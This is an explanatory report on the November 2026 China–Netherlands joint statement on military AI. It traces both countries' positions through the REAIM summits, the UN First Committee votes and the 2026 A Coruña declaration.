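# The November 2026 China–Netherlands statement on the governance of military AI

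## What the two ministers agreed, and the terms needed to follow it

On 25 November 2026 the foreign ministers of China and the Netherlands, Wang Yi and Tom Berendsen, met in Beijing and issued a statement of the points on which their governments agree. The English text, the Dutch government's *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), covers subjects from climate policy to trade and includes one sentence on military AI. In that sentence, both countries support stronger multilateral governance (norms and procedures that many states agree on) of the military applications of AI, and support the United Nations in "fulfilling its due role". In a separate paragraph on trade, they reaffirm the importance of their talks on export controls, the rules that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. The Chinese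 version, Xinhua's *中荷外长共识声明* (2026), has a slightly firmer title, "consensus statement".

### What counts as military AI

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, and most of it is not a weapon. A study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists command and control, intelligence, logistics, training and office work alongside autonomy in drones (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*). According to the study, governments also disagree about what counts as "military". Some countries use their armed forces to guard borders, fight organised crime or bring relief after floods, while others confine them to the battlefield. A camera system that identifies faces at a border crossing could therefore be military AI in one country and police equipment in another.

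Predictive maintenance is at the harmless end of the range of military uses of AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, lists it among the uses with no direct link to combat. Such software might compare sensor readings from a helicopter engine with records of earlier failures to show mechanics which part to replace. It doesn't pick targets, but its errors can still be serious, since a helicopter may stay on the ground for no reason or fly when it shouldn't.

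Decision-support systems are used closer to the fighting. They analyse data and propose options or targets to a human, who decides. For example, a program might combine drone footage with intercepted radio traffic, mark a building as a probable command post and add it to a list of proposed targets. An officer then approves or removes the entry. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Palayer and Bruun (2025) apply the term to AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. They also mention reported uses of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

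Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without an officer's approval or any other human action. The news agency AFP, in ABS-CBN News' *Countries urge action for rules on AI use in war*, gave the example of a "swarm" of drones that flies into enemy territory and chooses its own targets there. The usual term in UN papers is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but governments have never agreed on a definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe one disagreement in the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because they fear that looser wording would include guided missiles. Most other states answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The definition matters to each government because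 it could affect which of its weapons a future rule covers.

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person makes the final decision, but in practice this difference can become small. The concerns that governments sent to the Secretary-General included the shrinking time for decisions and people's excessive trust in what the software proposes. An officer who has a few seconds for each building, and a system that has usually been right before, may end up approving every strike it proposes. Legally, a human has decided each strike, though it is hard to say what that human added. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to this case.

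### Why autonomous weapons have talks of their own

The separation is partly an accident of timing. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts has led that work since 2017. Diplomats only began to give the rest of military AI sustained attention in 2023, when the Geneva group already had its own mandate, vocabulary and specialists. When the UN General Assembly took up military AI in 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

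The debate on autonomous weapons also differs in substance, because it is about which types, if any, states should ban and what limits should apply to the others. That question makes little sense for AI used in engine maintenance, and it is not obvious how to ask it even about a targeting program, which an army can use carefully or carelessly. Governments also have clearer views on autonomous weapons, which is the older subject. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, while only 31 did so on the rest of military AI in 2025.

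The UN handles civilian AI separately from both. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are limited to non-military uses. Wang and Berendsen covered all of this in one paragraph, with one sentence on AI's effect on economic and social development and the next on its military applications, but different UN bodies would deal with those two subjects.

### From joint statement to treaty

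A joint statement is the weakest kind of international text on military AI. Neither government takes on an obligation under international law. Each makes a political commitment, a public undertaking that it can abandon, though doing so would bring some embarrassment and lost trust. The Dutch government files the November text on its website as a "diplomatic statement". The firmest promises in the text are to meet, including for new bilateral consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. If China cancelled those consultations, the Netherlands could complain but would have no legal claim.

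Such texts do accumulate, though, and a government finds it somewhat harder to disown a statement it has repeated. In Beijing, the ministers invoked a partnership from 2014 and a six-point consensus that an earlier Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, had reached on a visit to China. The Dutch government (2025) published that consensus at the time, and the second point already promised continued contact over semiconductor technology.

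A summit declaration has no more legal force than a joint statement, but more governments back it. On military AI, the main examples come from the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Each government decides whether to endorse the text, and one that declines takes on no commitment. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Netherlands endorsed the list, but China and the United States did not. Governments evidently think that endorsing even a non-binding text has consequences. Yasmin Afina, one of the UNIDIR researchers named above and an adviser on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

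General Assembly resolutions carry weight because all 193 UN members have one vote each. On disarmament, however, they are only recommendations, and a state that ignores one breaks no law, even if it voted in favour. The Assembly can assign work to the UN itself. Its first resolution on military AI, 79/239 of December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to gather views and write the report mentioned above. A year later, the Assembly decided to convene three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Both decisions were carried out, but neither required any army to change what it was doing.

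Only a treaty creates legal duties, and only for the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it. A party must carry out what it has accepted, change its own laws where necessary, and answer to the other parties for a breach. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the UN to get them done. China joined neither treaty, so neither binds its army. The ladder is therefore a little misleading, because a treaty without the major military powers may restrain less than a weaker text that they accept and mostly follow.

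Even without a treaty on military AI, international humanitarian law already limits how China and the Netherlands may use it. That law requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The Geneva experts have agreed that it applies to autonomous weapons. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The open dispute is whether existing law is enough.

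### How the First Committee and the CCW decide

A resolution on disarmament starts in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, where every UN member has a seat. One or more governments submit a draft and look for co-sponsors, and the committee votes, usually in late October or early November. If the draft wins a majority, the committee recommends it to the full Assembly, which holds its own vote some weeks later. The same states vote both times, so the outcome rarely changes, but a resolution can seem to have two dates. The Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) gives 6 November 2024 for what became resolution 79/239, the date of the committee vote. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December.

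No state has a veto in either vote. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Japanese draft on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reported that China and Russia, both nuclear powers, were among the seven that voted against it.

States decide by consensus under the CCW, which means that a text passes only if no party objects. The expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 also requires it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument "by consensus". A single government can therefore reject the final text, or object to one sentence after another until there is little left to adopt. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed with 164 votes in favour and 6 against. Russia and the United States both voted against it, and either could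 have blocked the same text alone under the CCW.

The usual defence of consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and that anything they do accept has a fair chance of affecting what they build. Critics prefer the General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a decision and states without a mission in Geneva can take part. As of 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, most governments still considered the CCW in Geneva the right place to discuss autonomous weapons and treated the discussions in New York as an addition. Both sides have a point, because a military power can be outvoted in New York without changing its arsenal, and can also keep the Geneva talks going for years without agreeing to anything.

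### Why these two countries

Rules on military AI would mean much less without China. Bruun and colleagues count China and the United States as the two leading AI powers. At A Coruña the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called China a major AI country. Li said that it would continue to bring AI into its armed forces as its security required, but would not enter an arms race with other countries, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *大陸代表：不與其他國家開展AI軍備競賽*. Outsiders can see little of how China is doing this. A Bloomberg report from September 2026, The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, found it unclear which AI models the Chinese military uses, but found that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had been trying to obtain advanced chips from the American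 company Nvidia.

The Netherlands has far less weight, but the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, summarising the South China Morning Post, places it among the ten European NATO members that spend the most on defence in dollars. In November 2026 the Dutch government announced that it wanted to expand the country's defence industry and technology base by 40% by 2030, partly by investing in uncrewed and autonomous systems. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, had argued at A Coruña that Russia's and China's speed made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

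Dutch influence on the governance of military AI comes mostly from diplomacy. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, which drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Dutch government (2023). With South Korea, it sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chairs the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. John Gong, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that Europe is not a main developer of the most advanced AI but matters in its governance.

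The Netherlands is also home to ASML, which makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, used to print circuit patterns on chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), citing Reuters, noted in its report on Berendsen's visit that ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company. Advanced AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, and chipmakers need machines like ASML's to produce them, so Dutch export licences affect how quickly China can build up its own supply for civilian and military use. Berendsen's government is therefore a sponsor of the UN texts on military AI and also decides which of these machines China may buy.

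## From first positions to two UN resolutions, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 China gave the expert group in Geneva a position paper that dealt only with autonomous weapons. In December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, brought a paper on military AI in general to a CCW review conference. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, called the paper the first of its kind under the convention. The Dutch government took up military AI in general soon afterwards and held a summit on it in The Hague in 2023. By the end of 2025 the two governments had both endorsed one summit text, taken different positions on the next, and voted for the same two UN resolutions.

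### China's papers, 2021 to 2025

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), made requests of all states under eight headings, from strategy to scientific cooperation. No government would publicly refuse many of these, such as obeying humanitarian law and training the people who operate the systems. Other requests were more specific. The ministry said that weapon systems using AI must be under human control, that a person must be able to suspend them at any time, and that final responsibility must always lie with a human. It also asked governments to divide military uses of AI into tiers and categories for regulation, restrict the military use of data, and avoid the premature use of technology that could do serious harm.

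The ability to suspend a weapon is probably the hardest of these to provide. An operator who wants to stop a drone in flight needs a working radio link, and jamming that link is a common defence against drones. Armies add autonomy partly so that a drone can carry on without the link. Taken literally, China's condition would rule out much of what makes autonomy attractive to armies, but the ministry didn't explain what should happen when the link fails.

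On strategy, the ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, Beijing's usual word for American dominance. The concern about advantage is real, because a government that expects to fall hopelessly behind may rush poorly tested systems into service or treat a crisis as its last chance to act. But armies buy AI to gain some advantage, and the ministry accepted in the same paper that countries would go on developing advanced weapons. It did not say when an advantage becomes absolute, so China can repeat the request while it builds up its own forces. In 2021 Beijing also had less to give up than Washington, because the United States had the stronger chip and AI companies.

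*Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, attributed the paper to China's wish to appear a responsible international player. That is plausible, but the same would be true of most governments that publish such papers, and it doesn't settle whether China means what it wrote.

Under the last of the eight headings, which has less to do with armies, China opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which in practice include export controls. A Chinese delegate returned to the point in November 2024, at the First Committee meeting that approved the first Dutch–South Korean resolution. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military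 Domain*, the delegate argued that some countries play down export controls because they cover less than 1% of world trade, but that this 1% can be the most advanced equipment. Beijing thinks rules on military AI and access to technology belong in one discussion. The Dutch–South Korean resolution does not mention export controls.

In July 2022, China began a working paper on autonomous weapons with a section on military AI in general, which it tied to the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme for international security (China, 2022). That November, Li submitted another paper, on AI and ethics. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* lists the paper's main points, including a warning that misuse of AI could undermine human dignity and disrupt existing legal systems. In April 2025, China sent the UN its views on military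 AI for the Secretary-General's report.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), kept the requests about absolute advantage and human control, under the slogan of a "people-centered approach". It left out the firmer 2021 requests for the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, for self-restraint in research and for limits on military data. It added "agile governance", a call for rapid responses to risk, and a caution against hindering innovation. It also called for frameworks based on "broad participation and extensive consensus" instead of the "universal international regime" it had wanted in 2021. The 2025 text is shorter and cites the 2021 paper with approval, so China hasn't withdrawn anything, but it now asks less of armies.

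The later paper is also more direct about the UN. In 2021 the ministry mentioned multilateralism without naming the UN, although it submitted the paper under a UN-backed convention. In 2025 it asked states to support the United Nations in "fulfilling its due role". Wang and Berendsen used the same phrase in the sentence on military AI in their November 2026 statement, so that part of the sentence was standard Chinese wording at least a year and a half before the two ministers met.

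China's stated reason for preferring the UN is that everyone can take part. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that bodies such as the First Committee "must be strengthened, not weakened", and a month later the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that called for reviving multilateral work and covered AI. China also has practical reasons that it doesn't advertise. A summit's host invites the guests and usually leads the drafting, whereas at the UN any government can submit a draft, and the many developing countries that share China's complaint about export controls each have a vote. At the November 2024 meeting, the First Committee also adopted a Chinese-initiated text on the peaceful use of technology by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. China can also block proposals it dislikes under the CCW's consensus rule.

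### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch government was more concerned with how armies use AI than with which army is ahead. In its account of the 2024 resolution, it asked who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether it can be right to trust AI with life-and-death decisions, and how to prevent an arms race. It hoped to lay a foundation for "international norms that countries must follow".

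The Netherlands never wanted to keep AI out of the armed forces. According to the Government of the Netherlands, Kajsa Ollongren, the defence minister in 2023, said that AI would allow faster and better-informed decisions, protect Dutch troops and limit casualties. She wanted to work on responsible use with partners in the EU and NATO, and with companies and researchers. A norm on responsible use would apply equally to small and large armies, but it would not settle how strong either should be, which is the subject of China's request about absolute advantage.

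The two approaches met at the first REAIM summit, on 15 and 16 February 2023. Officials attended alongside companies, academics and campaigners, and firms showed their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". The organisers did not invite Russia. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed the closing text, the Call to Action.

The Call to Action says that armed forces should use AI in line with international law, that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions, and that military personnel need to understand the limits of the systems they work with. It invites each country to draw up its own strategy or principles. It does not rule out any weapon or any use of AI, and it sets no deadline. A government could endorse the text without changing anything its army was doing, which helps explain how China, the United States and the Netherlands could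 all endorse it.

China's representative, Tan Jian, told the 2023 summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN. China also endorsed the summit's own text, which came from outside the UN, so in 2023, at least, it did not see such texts as an alternative to working through the UN.

The summit also led to a Global Commission of independent experts, set up to clarify what military AI is and how armies can develop and use it responsibly. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025 at a UN Security Council debate it had convened. Bruun and colleagues note that the launch kept the REAIM process active after the third summit was delayed until February 2026.

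### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. Ruben Brekelmans, who had succeeded Ollongren as Dutch defence minister, described the first summit as mostly about shared understanding and the second as a move towards action. The new text, the Blueprint for Action, dealt with practice in more detail, covering the risk assessments armies should make, the human control they should keep and the steps rivals could take to reassure one another.

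The Blueprint also addressed weapons of mass destruction, including the danger that AI could help terrorists or others acquire them. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint, which was not binding. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

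China has published little about its reasons. In the paper it sent to the UN seven months later, it recalled its own initiatives on military AI but mentioned neither the Blueprint nor the summits. The closest it has come to an official explanation is the general preference it stated there for "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties" and wide consensus. That would be a reason to decline a summit text, but it would have applied equally to the one China endorsed in The Hague.

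Analysts and commentators outside China have inferred other explanations. One is that American allies ran the process, but they also ran it in 2023, so this can't explain the change unless China had become less tolerant of it since then. Another is the nuclear passage, which fits the timing better because it was new in 2024. A third possibility is that the Blueprint was more specific and China did not want to be held to details of military practice.

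On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi evidently had no objection to the principle in that form, which narrows the nuclear explanation to the ways the Seoul wording differed. The Seoul wording also covered actions that inform the decision, such as analysing radar data to warn a president that an attack has begun. It closely followed a formula that the United States, Britain and France had published in 2022, which may have made it less attractive to China. The Lima understanding was a political commitment with no verification, and neither side had to disclose what software its nuclear forces use. Still, it shows that China could accept a sentence on nuclear weapons and AI when it had settled the wording directly with the United States.

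### The first UN resolution

Within two months of the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea had submitted a resolution to the First Committee. The Dutch delegate reported more than 60 co-sponsors and called for an approach that included as many views as possible. The South Korean delegate wanted to bring many countries into the discussion. At the UN, this meant including governments that had not attended the summits or had declined to endorse their texts.

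UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), describes responsible AI as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy, and used in compliance with international law. This applies throughout a system's life, from early design through testing and sale to its withdrawal from service. The Assembly named dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It also named possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians.

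The Assembly referred to the need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". This is weaker than the wording in China's own papers, that weapon systems "must be under human control". The Assembly encouraged states, without obliging them, to hold discussions, assess the risks and help developing countries. The only new task was the Secretary-General's report, which was also to catalogue existing proposals for norms.

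The resolution overlapped with much of China's position, including on the arms race and help for developing countries, but did not include its request about absolute military advantage. The Assembly did not name the Call to Action or the Blueprint, so a government could vote for the resolution without approving of the summits.

The committee vote on 6 November 2024 was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The UN General Assembly vote on 24 December was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions and 27 members not voting. China, the Netherlands and the United States all voted yes, according to the Assembly's record.

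The UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, followed in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions to it, from 31 states as well as the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and companies. Many states wanted flexible rules that would apply to particular uses of AI, not to the underlying technology. Governments proposed 11 priorities for further talks, including shared definitions, transparency and systems that directly support combat. The report also recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the work and weaken more inclusive efforts.

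That last point is the best argument for China's preference, and other governments evidently share it. If one group of states develops its norms at REAIM summits and another follows an American declaration, an army can choose whichever text suits it. But few states made submissions, which suggests that many governments didn't yet have much of a position to bring to a universal forum. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also urged the nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

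### The second resolution and the American vote

In autumn 2025, the Netherlands and South Korea made a smaller proposal, for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following year. The Dutch delegate argued for going "step by step" at the First Committee's meeting on 6 November, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate said that some countries were ready to move quickly and others were still working out a national approach, so the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint". The UN secretariat estimated the additional cost at about $78,000, mostly for conference services. The exchanges would end with a factual summary for the next session of the First Committee.

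Some states objected even to this. Russia argued that the draft promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use", a term unknown to international humanitarian law, and that the existing UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Iran also found the term ambiguous and thought it too early to claim that existing law fully applied to AI. Belarus wanted clearer definitions.

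Mexico voted for the resolution but had similar doubts about "responsible". Its delegate said that states had not yet had a chance to agree on what the word meant, and that the sponsors had decided in advance. Mexico also complained of resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt, a member of the sponsors' core group, also wanted stronger language on human control, and it did not want the opportunities of military AI given the same weight as its dangers. These criticisms are fair. The text gained much of its support by leaving "responsible" broad and human control vague, and both would have to be defined more precisely before an officer could apply them.

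The United States, which had voted for the first resolution a year earlier, voiced the sharpest opposition to the second. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over AI and American forces, and called the attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. The United States remained willing to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

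This overstates what the resolution did, since three days of informal talks could not control anything. The United States objected to where the talks might lead, and that concern had some basis, because the agenda included proposals for norms and "next steps". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, linked the vote to President Trump's call for American victory in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and to the views of technology executives who regard even mild international controls as a threat. The American position was now nearly the opposite of China's, since the United States was willing to talk outside the UN while China wanted the UN to have the central role.

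The committee adopted the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It became resolution 80/58. Burundi, Israel and the United States had all voted yes in 2024. The margin hardly changed, but the resolution had lost the support of the United States, one of the two leading AI powers.

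China voted yes in the committee, but its votes on individual paragraphs are more informative than the overall vote. Opponents had asked for separate votes on parts of the text. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), shows China voting for at least ten of the 14 paragraphs put to separate votes. These included the first operative paragraph, which the United States opposed and on which India abstained because it refers to human rights law, and a paragraph that, in Russia's view, contained the disputed idea of responsible use. China also voted to keep two paragraphs that Russia accused of promoting exclusive formats, above all the REAIM summits. Mexico abstained on one of these, so a government could object to the passage and still support the resolution.

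China reliably supported the Dutch resolution, but Bruun and colleagues do not name it among the main co-sponsors. China also gave no explanation of its vote, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

### AI in nuclear command

On the same day in December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on nuclear weapons, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that Mexico proposed it. The General Assembly's catalogue lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as partners.

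The resolution concerns the command, control and communications system that a nuclear power uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. AI could be used at each stage, for instance to search satellite images for signs of a launch. According to Klare, many experts fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty decision. A president would still give the order, but might do so in response to a launch that never happened. The Assembly therefore demanded human control and oversight over the whole system, including any AI in it. The understanding in Lima was much narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

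The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so they probably did not object to that principle. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of nuclear deterrence.

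Neither China nor the Netherlands voted against the resolution. China was the only one of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, that did not oppose it. But neither country necessarily supported it, because the UN's account of the meeting names only the nine opponents and does not show whether either was among the 44 countries that abstained. China explained its vote in the committee, which it had not done for the Dutch–South Korean draft, and such explanations often contain reservations.

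### Does China prefer UN texts?

China's papers, its refusal in Seoul and its votes in New York suggest that it prefers UN texts to summit texts, though not all of its record fits this pattern.

| Text | Forum | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
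| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | General Assembly | In favour | In favour |
| Draft of resolution 80/58, November 2025 | First Committee | In favour | Against |
| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | General Assembly | Abstained | Against |
| Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, December 2025 | General Assembly | Did not vote against | Against |

Two rows of the table count against the simple claim that China accepts UN texts but not summit texts. China endorsed the Call to Action, which was a summit text, and it abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, a UN text with wide support. The votes on the second Dutch–South Korean resolution weaken the claim further. China did not abstain on the paragraphs that Russia said promoted the summits, as it could have done if it objected to the summits themselves.

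China's support seems to depend more on how much a text asks of governments than on where they adopted it. China supported the Call to Action, which was general, and the two resolutions on military AI, which mainly organised reports and discussions. It did not support the Blueprint, which covered military practice, or the resolution on autonomous weapons, which called on states to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In February 2026 it also did not support the A Coruña principles.

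American support or opposition explains little about China's votes, since China voted yes in 2024, when the United States did too, and again in 2025, when the United States did not. The change in the American position may still have made the second vote more useful to Beijing, because China could now appear as the major military power that supported the UN, while agreeing only to three days of talks.

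The forum probably matters as well. A government that endorses a summit text puts its own name to every paragraph, whereas a vote for a resolution only helps the Assembly adopt a recommendation that will pass anyway. China might therefore accept language in New York that it would decline in Seoul. Nobody has tested this properly, because no government has put the Blueprint's detailed passages to a vote in the First Committee. If the Netherlands and South Korea did so and China voted yes, the case that China prefers one forum to the other would be much stronger.

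The Dutch government could get more detailed commitments at the summits than at the UN, but from 2024 onwards it got them without China's support. China voted for the UN texts, which left human control vague.

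## Summit, Geneva talks and a third resolution, February to November 2026

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, two months after the General Assembly had adopted the second Dutch–South Korean resolution. Its closing text was more practical than those from The Hague and Seoul, and fewer governments endorsed it. The Netherlands endorsed it, but China did not, as in Seoul, and this time neither did the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea then returned to the UN, where China was willing to take part in talks on military AI but the United States was not.

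### What the A Coruña declaration asks of armies

Reuters counted 20 principles in the declaration. The published text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are background, and the other 21 are recommendations to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups.

Most of the declaration's provisions concern procedure. If an army wanted to use a program that picks out probable command posts from drone footage, its lawyers would review the program and its engineers would test it for that task. Some of the program's operators would help develop and test it, and all of them would train on it before using it in an operation. The army would keep records so that investigators could later work out why a building had appeared on a target list, and would have a procedure for reporting incidents. It would also set out a clear chain of command so that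 individual officers could answer for what happened. A "Chief Responsible AI Officer", or someone with a similar job, would coordinate this work within the government.

Armies already do much of this for other equipment. Doing all of it would still delay new software, which would matter to a government that fears falling behind.

The wording leaves states plenty of room to do less than it suggests. They should "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. They could also share national policies, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis, but these steps are all voluntary, and some apply only "where consistent with national security". One paragraph, more forward-looking than is usual in diplomacy, warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. It also mentions artificial general intelligence and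 superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities.

The declaration is weaker on human control than China's own papers and doesn't use the term. It says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the task, and the operator's training and fatigue. This flexibility is realistic, because an officer who approves a supply route needs less time and information than one who approves an air strike. But it also lets each army decide how much involvement is enough.

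The A Coruña declaration doesn't mention nuclear weapons either. If the nuclear passage in the Seoul Blueprint had been the main reason China refused it in 2024, China should have found the new text easier to accept. The comparison is imperfect, because the declaration explicitly builds on the Blueprint, and endorsing it could have looked like a late acceptance of the Seoul text. Still, the nuclear explanation is now weaker, and it seems more likely that China did not want to be tied to detailed rules on military practice.

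### Why so few governments endorsed it

In Seoul, about two thirds of the governments endorsed the Blueprint, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. In A Coruña, only 35 of 85 endorsed the text, though by July the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* had grown to 45. About two thirds of these countries are European. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear powers among them, and Pakistan's inclusion shows that a close partner of China could endorse the text. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are missing, which helps China argue that the summits don't represent the world.

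Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). They didn't explain the connection, but a government that relies on American protection might well hesitate to sign a text that the United States had declined.

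The other explanation was the unease Yasmin Afina described about more concrete policies. Her UNIDIR colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned reporters in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments hesitate to restrict themselves when their adversaries may not do the same. These explanations are compatible, and countries' reasons probably differed.

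The American refusal is harder to explain than the Chinese one. A few months earlier, the US delegation had rejected any UN authority over AI but offered to discuss military AI elsewhere. It rejected UN authority again in February, when the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on civilian AI by 117 votes to 2. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and promised support for "like-minded nations working together". The REAIM summits were a forum of this kind, outside the UN and run largely by American allies. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States had not rejected the summits as firmly as it had rejected a UN role, but it had suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI. It was therefore putting little effort into the alternatives to the UN that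 it said it preferred.

### China's explanation in A Coruña

Li Chijiang presented China's position as "human-centered military artificial intelligence", an idea the foreign ministry had called "people-centered" in 2025. Li said this meant following international humanitarian law and keeping weapon systems under human control. Li also asked countries to drop the "obsession with absolute military advantage", revived the 2021 idea of regulating military AI in tiers, and called for the UN to play its "due role". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives an English version of Li's statement.

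Li's promise that China would not enter an arms race is difficult to test, because governments in an arms race usually believe they are only keeping up. Li also promised that China's policy would be transparent, which is easier to check. Sharing national policies and methods of legal review, as set out in the A Coruña declaration, would have been a modest way to show this transparency. China could have offered to do this without endorsing the rest of the text.

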